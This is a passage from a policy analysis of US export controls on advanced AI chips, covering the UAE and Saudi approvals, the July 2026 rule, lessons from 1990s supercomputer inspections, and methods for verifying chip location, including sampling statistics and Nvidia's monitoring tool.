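| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Other countries | 27 | 7 | 26% |

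China objected to the visits on grounds of sovereignty and refused to allow any for the 105 computers that had arrived before the June 1998 memorandum. Another 82 arrived later but lacked a Chinese end-user certificate, which was a condition of China's promise. The United States was partly to blame for these missed visits, because Commerce did not require exporters to obtain the certificate until February 1999, eight months after the memorandum.

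A right to inspect is of limited use without enough inspectors. Even outside China, which resisted inspections, Commerce checked only 103 of 199 computers. Most of the remaining visits were waiting for an embassy to act or were planned for the following year. A typical team had two agents, who spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries.

Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favorable, meaning officials had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with its licence or exemption. That count excluded an unfinished check, which found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

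When inspectors completed a visit, they noted the serial number, asked who had remote access, and looked for signs of military ownership. But in May 2000, GAO concluded in testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the checks, "as traditionally conducted", did not verify what buyers used the computers for.

Commerce warned that rising computing power and falling prices would soon make it impossible to visit every machine. GAO replied that Commerce had no analysis showing when this would happen. In July 1999, the government raised the licensing threshold to 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and six months later it raised the threshold for military buyers to 6,500. Commerce still had to visit every machine above 2,000 MTOPS, including those it no longer considered sensitive enough to license. The Congressional Research Service recorded in *High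 Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that some people considered the safeguards ineffective.

### How AI chips differ from supercomputers

Some of the differences make inspections easier. In 1998, officials had to find 390 computers in 19 countries. The example company's 500 racks will be in one data center, so one well-prepared team could examine a much larger share of the computing power in a single trip. The team could also compare the racks with the building's electricity use.

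Quantity is harder to control now than in the 1990s, when the thresholds applied to the speed of a single computer. With AI chips, the danger comes from collecting many of them, and an operator can add a few racks at a time after an inspection. An assurance about the first 500 racks should therefore require the company to report any more racks it installs at the site or connects to it.

The number of users also matters more. A university that bought a supercomputer might have had a few outside users, whom an inspector could ask about during a visit. A company renting out 36,000 chips may have hundreds of customers and gain new ones every week. An inspector who visits once a year can't keep track of them, so Malaysia would have to promise access to records between visits.

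The governments making the promises are also in different positions. China had an obvious reason to limit what inspectors saw, because it was vouching for computers that the United States feared the Chinese military would use. With Malaysia, the United States fears instead that a company there will pass chips or computing power to somebody in China. Malaysia has less to hide than China did, but it also has less control over the people it would need to investigate, because they may be in another country.

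The supercomputer rules also show the risk of tying required inspections to a fixed level of performance, because AI chips would outgrow it just as computers did. Malaysia and the United States could avoid this problem by listing the 500 racks by serial number and setting dates to review the terms. They could then end the inspections when the chips were too old to matter, without having to agree on an end date now.

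## The Gulf purchases: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved two purchases of nearly the same size as the hypothetical Malaysian order. It allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Eight months later, BIS stopped requiring a licence for G42's purchases, but Humain still needs one. The Emirati and Saudi governments made promises to get the chips, and officials have disclosed only part of what they promised.

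### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother. He can make G42 keep a promise more easily than a Malaysian minister could make a private company do so, but he also has less reason to tell Washington if G42 breaks it.

*'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reports that the Biden administration considered G42 a security risk because of its ties to Chinese companies and government agencies. In December 2023, G42 announced that it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. After G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board.

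Microsoft said that a first-of-its-kind binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* adds that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. As auditor, Microsoft can see records that an embassy official can't, but its audits are not independent because it profits when G42 buys more computing power.

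The UAE's break with China was also narrower than it sounded. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes Emirati officials as claiming to separate from China in AI while trying to keep broader economic ties with both China and the United States. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also raised concerns about the UAE's connection to the evasion of sanctions and export controls (FDD, 2025). A trading company in Dubai could still resell servers even if G42 removed its Huawei equipment.

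### The May 2025 framework

The United States and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025, when President Trump visited the region. American officials have described its investment terms only in outline. The UAE promised to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), but the announcement does not define the term. The UAE has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its trade minister said in July 2026 that the investment was ahead of schedule.

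The chip numbers come from press reports. While the United States and the UAE were still negotiating, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year through 2027. Fortune carried the story as *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), which reported that one-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the UAE.

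If all 500,000 were GB300-class chips, one year's imports would total 30 billion TPP. That is 38 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary country over three years. G42's share would be 100,000 chips a year. Over three years, that would be equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, which is within Bloomberg's estimate of 1 million to 1.5 million for the company.

The figure counts chips rather than computing power, so the same 500,000 would supply at least 70 billion TPP if they were Rubin chips. Neither the July 2026 rule nor its announcement includes the 500,000 figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the two governments still treat it as a limit.

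### The first licences and the 35,000 chips

Chip exports still required licences under the framework, and the first approvals came slowly. In October 2025, the Trump administration let a limited number of companies in the UAE receive Nvidia chips but reportedly left out G42 (Semafor, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had "gold-standard" security to keep chips from reaching China.

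G42 got its approval a month later, on the same day as Humain. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gave the quantity and said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not list them. It also said BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests some details were still open when Commerce announced the approvals.

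*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that the people who discussed the approvals with Hawkins would not describe the security conditions. Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports* reports that G42 would run the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical and compliance controls that G42 had built to Commerce's guidelines and secured approval for.

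In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* raised the idea of publishing the requirements as part of a clear plan for Gulf exports. Publication would also help other buyers. If BIS wanted the Malaysian company to meet the same standard, the company would need to know the standard before designing its building.

Like the Malaysian order, the approval was about 2.7 times the ordinary country quota BIS had set in the Diffusion Rule a year earlier. It was only about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had wanted.

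Commerce reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis on the law and security website Just Security. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42.

American officials did ask for evidence about who was using the chips. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a *common operating picture*. He said this monitoring system would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of US export rules. TNW reports that he called it "unprecedented".

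Two months later, the State Department sounded less certain, saying in a statement about a March 26 meeting that G42 and its American partners "are exploring" such a system. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) also quotes the department as promising continued chip access "with demonstrable security compliance" and describing the Regulated Technology Environment as already operational. G42's own controls therefore probably existed by the spring, but the system for giving the United States visibility into them was still only planned.

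### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical, biological and missile concerns, and added it to group A:5. Countries in A:5 can use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission that covers many military, satellite and industrial goods.

The change of group did not free AI chips for everyone in the UAE, as Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* points out. It would have done so if BIS had stopped there, because BIS was not then enforcing its destination-based licence requirement for countries in A:5. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE separately and exempted a list of approved entities. The list, in the new Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, has three kinds of recipient:

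- **UAE government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. They can receive chips without a licence and use STA for other goods. State-owned companies, contractors and grantees do not qualify through them.
- **G42 and Core42**, G42's cloud computing company. They can receive chips without a licence but can't use STA, and their approval has an end date.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries.** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI can receive chips without a licence and use STA.

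The 2026 rule includes the UAE's armed forces and gives the Ministry of Defense broader access than G42. This is a big change from the supercomputer rules of the 1990s, which were stricter for military buyers in the UAE than for civilian ones.

BIS wrote no quantity limit into the rule. G42 could order 36,000 GB300s, or ten times as many, without an application naming the data center, explaining the financing or describing its customers. The Federal Register table doesn't tie the chips to a building either, because its address column for G42 and Core42 contains only the word "reserved".

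The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list. For example, if Core42 orders 100 racks and installs and runs them all itself, the exporter needs no licence. But if an unlisted Emirati bank will run 20 of them in its own building, the bank is an end user and the exporter needs a licence. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises exporters to check every end user as well as the purchaser.

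The bank could avoid the problem by renting the 20 racks from Core42 over the internet. Core42 would still be the end user, so the condition does little to control who uses the computing power.

### How other buyers can join the list

Any other company in the UAE can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether it should join the list. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company.

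Unlike the ordinary licensing process, the new procedure gives the Departments of Defense and Energy no stated role. Yet an approval could cover far more chips than any single licence, because an approved company could place an unlimited number of orders.

BIS says it will judge requests to use STA case by case, considering American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record. It published no separate criteria for chips. A reviewer could still ask about planned purchases, but the approval would not limit the company to those plans.

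MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, is not on the list, but BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications "involving" MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. MGX might be the buyer named in such an application, or it might be financing the company that is. BIS did not explain which it meant, or what evidence would lead it to refuse an application.

Officials still have more control in MGX's case than in G42's, because they will see each application before the chips leave and can limit the quantity or add conditions. The promise of a favorable review mainly makes it harder for them to refuse.

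### The April 2027 deadline

The approval for G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027. Egan and colleagues give April 10, but the Federal Register text has April 6 in both places where the date appears, and April 6 is 270 days after the rule took effect.

BIS wrote in the rule's explanatory preamble that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. Under the regulation itself, which doesn't mention becoming a U.S. company, their authorization will expire automatically on that date unless BIS gives further notice.

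Under the regulation's wording, G42 could reorganize as an American company and still lose its approval if BIS issued no notice. BIS would probably issue one, because the preamble shows what BIS intended. But G42 can't be sure that any particular reorganization will be enough, because BIS did not define "U.S. companies".

The term could mean at least three things. G42 could register a parent company in Delaware, which would take a few days and change very little. It could move its headquarters, including the managers who make decisions, to the United States. Or it could sell more than half of its shares to Americans. Emirati officials have reportedly promised the third option, a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security.

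In September 2026, TNW relayed a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were also considering setting up a new company in the United States. They had made no final decision, and a G42 representative declined to discuss confidential talks. G42 already has American investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but they do not control it.

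American ownership would help reviewers if it gave American courts power over the people who control the chips. An owner in California would have to answer a subpoena and could face prosecution for hiding a Chinese customer. An American fund that held 51 percent of the shares but left every decision to managers in Abu Dhabi would know much less about the customers. BIS should therefore check who appoints the managers and who can read the customer records, as well as who owns the shares.

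The deadline gives G42 a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to take delivery of as many chips as possible before April. The rule does not limit how many G42 can receive by then, and BIS did not say that G42 would have to return them if its approval lapsed.

### What oversight remains without a licence

BIS imposed the November 2025 security conditions through the licence process. New shipments to G42 no longer need a licence, so those conditions do not automatically apply to them. The first batch may also be free of the conditions, because section 750.7(i) of the EAR generally releases exporters and buyers from licence conditions once the same goods could be exported without a licence.

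G42 may have promised to apply its Regulated Technology Environment to all its chips, and the two governments may have agreed to keep some of the old conditions. If so, those commitments are in documents the public can't read. Just Security concluded that G42 could now buy millions of chips "without the security conditions" on earlier shipments. That correctly describes the published rule, but it may underestimate what the UAE has agreed to privately.

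BIS also loses much of its information about quantity, because the July rule does not require exporters to report chip shipments to approved entities. Exporters do have to report licence-free sales to American companies in Malaysia, so BIS could have a better count of Microsoft's chips in Malaysia than of G42's in the UAE.

Chips in the UAE remain subject to the EAR, so G42 can't ship them to China or sell them to an unlisted Emirati company without authorization. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. It warned in July that approval would not override the controls on dangerous end uses and end users in part 744 of the EAR.

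That warning became more important in November 2026 because of the new remote-access rule, which Morrison Foerster describes as an end-use control. The July approval does not override such controls, so G42 should need a licence for new chips if its data center supplies Chinese companies with more than the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP.

In July, Just Security warned that removing the licence requirement had also removed the limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the UAE. The November rule restores part of that protection. Until July, BIS could examine G42's customers before approving a sale. Now G42 and its supplier have to notice when the rule applies to them, and BIS will learn of a mistake only if somebody reports it or an investigation finds it. The rule also allows remote access to smaller amounts of computing power and exempts commercial recommender systems,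 such as those of online shops.

The November rule makes it unclear whether other Emirati buyers still need a licence for the most powerful controlled chips, including GB300s. In July, BIS kept the licence requirement for less powerful controlled chips by naming the UAE in the regulation. For the most powerful ones, as Baker McKenzie noticed, it instead said in the preamble that it would keep enforcing a worldwide requirement against the UAE. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally rescinded in November.

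The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not mention the UAE in its summary of the November rule. BIS probably intended the licence requirement for GB300s to continue, because requiring a licence for weaker chips but not for GB300s would make little sense. An exporter selling GB300s to an unlisted company in Dubai should confirm in the amended regulation that the requirement still applies, rather than rely on the July preamble.

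### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's agreements began in the same week of May 2025. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Others Strike Deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain* reports that Nvidia agreed to send Humain 18,000 GB300 chips, in one of several deals involving American chip and cloud companies. The export still needed authorization, and Humain had to wait for the same November approval as G42.

Hours before that approval, Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, roughly 17 times the number Commerce was about to allow. Humain and xAI also planned a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, according to Business Recorder. These announcements are evidence of what the companies hoped to build, but not of what Washington has approved.

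According to the March 2026 draft that Alper and Nellis saw, the Saudi government also had to give government-to-government assurances. Alper and Nellis did not describe these assurances, which might have included inspections and a ban on reexports, or only a general statement about protecting technology.

Their report also doesn't specify whether the UAE gave the same kind of assurance. The UAE had made security commitments, but the term "government-to-government assurance" comes only from the Saudi case.

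Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025. In October 2026, it announced a further plan with Nvidia to deploy about 27,000 GPUs in phases, starting before the end of the year. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the program would provide up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity and that larger deployments are planned from mid-2027.

Whether those GPUs fit within the November 2025 approval depends on which model they are and how many chips Humain has already received. Commerce approved "the equivalent of" 35,000 GB300s, which suggests that a more powerful chip uses up more of the allowance. If officials measure equivalence in TPP, the approval covers 10,500 to 15,000 Rubin chips, so 27,000 of them would need another approval.

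Saudi Arabia is still in group D:4, so Humain needs a licence for any chips beyond those BIS has already approved. BIS can ask what happened to the first batch before it approves the next, and it can refuse if Humain has not met the conditions. BIS gave up the chance to review G42's purchases in this way until at least April 2027.

### What each country promised and received

The public record is thinnest on security. The table separates what American officials have disclosed from what journalists and companies have added.

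| Agreement or decision | Disclosed by US officials | Reported by the press or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement behind Microsoft's 2024 investment | Little about its terms | Binding on both governments, with audit rights for Microsoft |
| May 2025 framework with the UAE | Cooperation on AI and chips, and matching investments | 500,000 chips a year, one-fifth for G42 |
| November 2025 approvals | Buyers, quantities, and the existence of conditions | G42's Regulated Technology Environment |
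| Saudi assurances | The existence of an AI partnership | That Washington required them |
| July 2026 rule | The full text | A promise of majority American ownership for G42 |

The two countries' positions were similar at the end of 2025 and are now far apart.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Matching investment in US AI infrastructure | Investment in the United States |
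| Security promises | Protection of US technology, and monitoring at G42 | Assurances whose contents are unpublished |
| Approved in November 2025 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain |
| Access since July 2026 | Unlimited for approved entities | Further licences needed |
| Review before the next large shipment | None for approved entities | BIS reviews the application |
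| End date | April 6, 2027, for G42 and Core42 only | None announced |

The UAE has publicly done more than Saudi Arabia to separate its main AI company, G42, from Chinese suppliers, and G42 agreed to monitoring that Saudi Arabia's Humain has not publicly matched. If the common operating picture works, it could give American officials better evidence about end use than an annual inspection in Saudi Arabia would.

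But BIS did not make the July approval depend on that system. A stronger arrangement would have let G42 buy without a licence once American officials had tested the monitoring and confirmed that it covered every cluster. The published deadline concerns G42's nationality, so an American company could meet it and an Emirati company could not, regardless of the quality of their customer records.

Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek the same treatment. BIS could defend treating G42 and Humain differently if it published the security standard that G42 had met, because Humain could then try to meet it. Without a published standard, a Saudi negotiator would reasonably conclude that the way to get better terms is to offer Washington more investment or military help.

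### Commerce's reasons and the Iran war

Commerce justified the July rule mainly by the UAE's value as an ally. It cited the country's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American military campaign against Iran. In the Federal Register notice, Commerce also described the UAE as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and a source of more than $1 trillion of investment.

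Sheikh Tahnoon, who leads G42, backed the military argument. After the war began, he approached the White House directly, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the improved chip access as a reward for the UAE's help.

A country that takes risks for the United States in a war has given evidence that it values the relationship, and it has more to lose by letting China use American chips. But this evidence is indirect, because the Emirati air force's help against Iran does not show who rents computing power from Core42. BIS gave better reasons when it cited the UAE's trade controls and cooperation with the American export control officer, but it published no figures on inspections, seizures or prosecutions.

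The war also makes the chips harder to check. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the site of Stargate UAE, the cluster that G42 is building with American partners. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when Just Security published its analysis. If a missile destroyed part of a building, an inspector would have trouble telling which servers it had destroyed and which somebody had removed beforehand.

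### The dispute over World Liberty Financial

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, criticized the July rule the day BIS announced it. She called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible national security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The article also reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company affiliated with the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

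The larger controversy concerns the ownership of World Liberty Financial. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, UAE-affiliated officials and entities paid half a billion dollars for nearly half of the company. *New report reveals how the United Arab Emirates*, by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff, says that Sheikh Tahnoon backed the investment and that the administration has since taken at least ten policy actions that benefit the UAE. It lists access to advanced chips among the benefits and argues that China also gained.

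Helberg rejected this account when Democrats raised the investment at the February hearing. He said the United States wants to export AI chips, so it was wrong to assume that the UAE could not otherwise have obtained the technology. On China, he said the administration had done "very thorough due diligence" and the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" to address American concerns, according to a report on MEXC. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42's former Chinese ties had been cut.

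The November 2025 approvals somewhat support Helberg's argument. Humain received the same quantity on the same published terms as G42, and G42 had waited ten months after the investment. The July rule is harder to explain that way, because only the UAE benefited. The UAE's help in the war or Sheikh Tahnoon's connections could account for the difference, but the order of events can't show which mattered more. TNW noted in September 2026 that nobody had made a finding of improper conduct.

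The financial ties matter to a reviewer even if they did not influence the decision. An official who found a problem at G42 would have to report it to the administration of a president whose family had received money from G42's chairman. Published conditions and outside audits would protect that official, because a breach that Congress could also see would be harder to ignore.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the rule nine days after it took effect. He called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). At an event described in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*, he said that a trusted control regime had to be "verified and viable".

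That is a reasonable standard, and Core42 may well meet it. Closer cooperation could strengthen security if it gave American officials continuous access to usage records, which a licence alone does not provide. But the company's critics cannot check, because neither government has published the rules of the Regulated Technology Environment or the results of an audit.

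## Checking that the chips are where they should be

Suppose BIS approves the Malaysian order and all 500 racks arrive. The licence and any assurance from Malaysia set out what should happen to them. Officials have six ways to check where the chips actually are.

| Check | What it can show | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery records | The cargo reached the right address | Exporter, carriers and customs |
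| Serial-number inventory | The operator can account for every chip it received | Operator and chipmaker |
| Post-shipment check | Officials saw the chips on the day they visited | Operator and its government |
| Outside audit | An auditor saw the chips, usually over a longer visit | Operator, and an auditor it doesn't control |
| Monitoring by the chipmaker | The chips are still running and reporting | Chipmaker and operator |
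| Signal-delay check | A chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Chipmaker, operator and whoever runs the server |

All six concern the hardware. A rack can stay in the right building for years while the wrong customer uses it over the internet.

### Delivery records and inventories

The exporter can show that it delivered the racks by producing the transport documents, the Malaysian import declaration and a receipt signed at the site. These papers come from different companies, so officials can check them against each other. For example, carriers weigh freight, and a GB300 rack weighs well over a tonne, so an airline record that listed 50 racks but the weight of ten would need an explanation.

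Delivery records fail as a check if one dishonest firm supplies most of them or if nobody compares them. They also cover only the delivery itself, so a rack that arrived in March can leave the site in April without any change to the records.

An inventory covers the time after that. The chipmaker knows the serial number of every GPU it sold, and the server maker knows which rack each one went into. BIS could make the exporter hand over a list of these serial numbers and racks as a licence condition, and have the Malaysian company report every three months the serial numbers of the GPUs installed in each rack. But the company writes the reports itself, so if it sold 20 racks, it could go on listing their serial numbers.

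Somebody therefore has to compare the list with the hardware. A printed label is poor evidence because anyone can copy it, and an electronic identity is much better. If each chip contains a secret key that never leaves it, an inspector can send the chip a random number and check that the reply carries that chip's digital signature. A different chip with a copied label can't produce that signature.

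Repairs complicate any inventory. If 3 percent of the company's 36,000 chips break each year (an assumed figure), it will legitimately replace 1,080 of them. An operator could report working chips as broken and sell them. To prevent this, officials need the chipmaker's record of which broken chips came back, and they should ask about any that didn't.

Electricity bills can reveal a large loss but not a small one. Under the earlier assumptions, the 500 racks draw about 68 megawatts at full power, and five of them draw about 0.7 megawatts. A data center's consumption varies by more than 0.7 megawatts from one day to the next, so the loss of five racks would not stand out. If half the racks were gone, the low bill would be hard to explain.

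### Visits by officials and auditors

In a post-shipment check, American officials visit the buyer after delivery, look at the goods and ask how the buyer is using them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) groups these visits with pre-licence checks as *end-use checks*. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes them as a critical element of the bureau's work.

A visit is stronger evidence than a report because the officials don't work for the company. But it covers only one day, the officials need the Malaysian government's permission, and long notice makes it easier for the operator to cheat. Officials also need to know the hardware, because someone who usually inspects machine tools may not notice that a liquid-cooled rack contains older GPUs.

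BIS has also had trouble documenting and following up on these visits. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General reported on how BIS had detected violations of the controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 (Commerce Department OIG 2026). It found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks, that inspectors had not sent evidence to their supervisors for review, and that BIS did not always open an investigative lead when a check went badly. The audit covers a period when BIS was enforcing large new controls in a hurry, and BIS's practice may have improved since. Even so, if a visit to the Malaysian site found the wrong chips, someone at BIS would still have to read the report and act on it.

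An outside auditor, such as an engineering or accounting firm, can do the same work without using up officials' time. It can send specialists and stay for two weeks, and the operator may find a private firm easier to accept than foreign officials. The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports missing racks may lose a client. BIS could reduce this problem by choosing the firm itself, having the operator pay a fixed fee whatever the result, and receiving the report at the same time as the operator. On a $2 billion order, even an expensive audit would add little to the cost.

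### How many chips to examine

Inspectors who count the racks will notice if some are missing, provided they know there should be 500. But if someone has replaced five racks with five racks of older or broken hardware, the inspectors will still count 500. To find the substitutes, they have to identify individual chips, and at a site with 36,000 chips they will probably check a sample.

Suppose somebody has replaced 1 percent of the chips, or 360, and the substitutes are scattered at random through the building. Each chip that the inspectors pick has a 99 percent chance of being genuine. The chance that 300 chips are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one substitute.

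Anyone stealing 360 chips would probably find it easier to take five whole racks. If the inspectors pick 50 of the 500 racks at random and examine every chip in them, they examine 3,600 chips, 12 times as many as before. Yet their chance of picking at least one of the five bad racks is much lower:

1 − (450/500 × 449/499 × 448/498 × 447/497 × 446/496) ≈ 0.41

They would have to check 225 racks to raise the chance to 95 percent. If the thief replaced whole racks, they would need to examine only one of the 72 chips in each rack they check.

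The inspectors should therefore check a few chips in many racks. Three hundred chips picked individually from the whole building would come from about 226 different racks, so that method detects scattered substitutes and whole racks of them about equally well. Checking one randomly chosen chip in each of the 500 racks would be better still, because it would be certain to expose a rack made up entirely of substitutes and would have about a 99 percent chance of exposing scattered ones.

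The chances depend heavily on how much somebody has taken:

| Racks replaced | Chips replaced | Chance of finding one by checking 50 racks | Racks to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 10% | 475 |
| 5 | 360 | 41% | 225 |
| 10 | 720 | 65% | 129 |
| 25 | 1,800 | 93% | 56 |

Officials have to decide how large a loss an inspection should detect. Five racks hold 21.6 million TPP, which is less than the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one company import in a year without a licence. An inspection of 50 racks would often miss a loss of five racks but would probably find a loss of 25. That may be good enough for a first inspection, but an operator who loses five racks undetected might lose five more the next year.

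These figures assume that the test always recognizes a substitute. If it works only half the time, perhaps because the inspectors rely on labels, the chance of finding a scattered substitute among 300 chips falls from 95 to 78 percent. The inspectors would have to examine about 600 chips to get back to 95 percent.

Random checks also depend on a complete list. If the company lists 495 racks and claims that the five bad ones belong to another tenant, the inspectors will never pick a bad rack, however many they sample. They should start from the exporter's shipping list, which the Malaysian company doesn't control, and ask to see every rack on it.

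Finally, the inspectors have to pick the 50 racks at random themselves, preferably after they arrive. If the company picks them, it will pick racks that hold the right chips, and if it learns the inspectors' choice a day early, it can move the right chips into those racks overnight. Recording each serial number during the visit also stops the company from showing the same chips again in another room.

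### How many sites officials could visit

BIS posts *export control officers* at embassies and consulates abroad to check how foreign companies comply with its rules. In June 2025 it had 12, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress for money to raise the number to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The next year's budget request would raise it from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* puts the increase at 40 officers, part of a total request for $450 million and 1,077 positions.

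These officers check all kinds of controlled goods. In June 2026, the Commerce Department OIG (2026) reported that they conducted post-shipment checks on less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. Most items are not worth a visit, which makes the low share less alarming.

By a rough estimate, 25 officers who did nothing else could make about 187 visits a year, checking one chip in each of 225 racks on every visit. If examining a chip takes 15 minutes, the checks take about 56 hours, or four days for two officers working separately. Preparation, travel and the report add two weeks for each officer, so each visit uses about six weeks of officers' time. The estimate assumes that every officer works 45 weeks a year.

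The officers have many other duties. If they spent a quarter of their time on large AI data centers, they could make about 47 visits a year, enough to visit 47 sites once or 23 sites twice. With 65 officers, they could make about 122 visits.

Geography reduces the number further. Suppose three of the 25 officers cover Southeast Asia. With a quarter of their time, they could visit five or six large sites a year across the region. Many of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects will never hold restricted chips, but if even one in five did, the officers would need about four years to visit each of those sites once. BIS can send agents from the United States for important cases, as the Commerce Department did for supercomputers in the 1990s, but those agents also have domestic cases.

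A sensible plan would reserve official visits for the largest sites and those where something looks wrong. BIS could require outside audits at the others and have its officers repeat part of a few randomly chosen audits to see whether they get the same results. The 500-rack order is large enough to justify a visit in its first year, while a buyer of six racks would probably never get one.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

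Software can monitor chips between visits. In 2025, Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which it describes as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for *neoclouds* (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The Malaysian company plans to rent out most of its chips, so it would probably count as a neocloud.

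The software uses server telemetry and communication delays as evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Telemetry consists of readings that servers produce about their own condition, and the delays give a rough idea of distance.

This kind of monitoring proves that certain chips are switched on, connected and running the software. It can't prove much about a chip that has stopped reporting, which might be broken, in storage, or in another country without an internet connection. Still, if 360 chips stopped reporting in the same week, inspectors would know where to start. BIS could require the operator to show an inspector any chip that hasn't reported for, say, two weeks.

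Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs at the end of November. That is less than three times the Malaysian order, and the approvals for G42 and Humain a year earlier allowed a combined 70,000 chips. The new requirement should increase the number of GPUs covered, but it doesn't apply to every foreign buyer. For example, it wouldn't apply to a Malaysian bank that bought racks for its own use, because the bank would not be a neocloud.

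Nvidia also has to get operators to comply, including those that bought their racks from another company. It can encourage them by offering or withholding commercial benefits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November that cloud providers in the region had to join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify as official partners. This would work well on a company that wants early access to the next generation of chips, but not on a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear, since it has no use for partner status.

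Nvidia has mixed incentives as a monitor. It could face penalties and new restrictions if its chips turned up in China, but it also earns money from every sale, and a tool that raised too many alarms would put sales at risk. Its description of the tool also suggests that customers give BIS the evidence during audits rather than continuously. Officials would learn more if the chips signed their own reports and BIS got a copy directly. Nvidia also says it will continue visiting customers after shipment. Those visits could add a great deal to BIS's few inspections if Nvidia shared the full results, including the bad ones.

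### Measuring distance by signal delay

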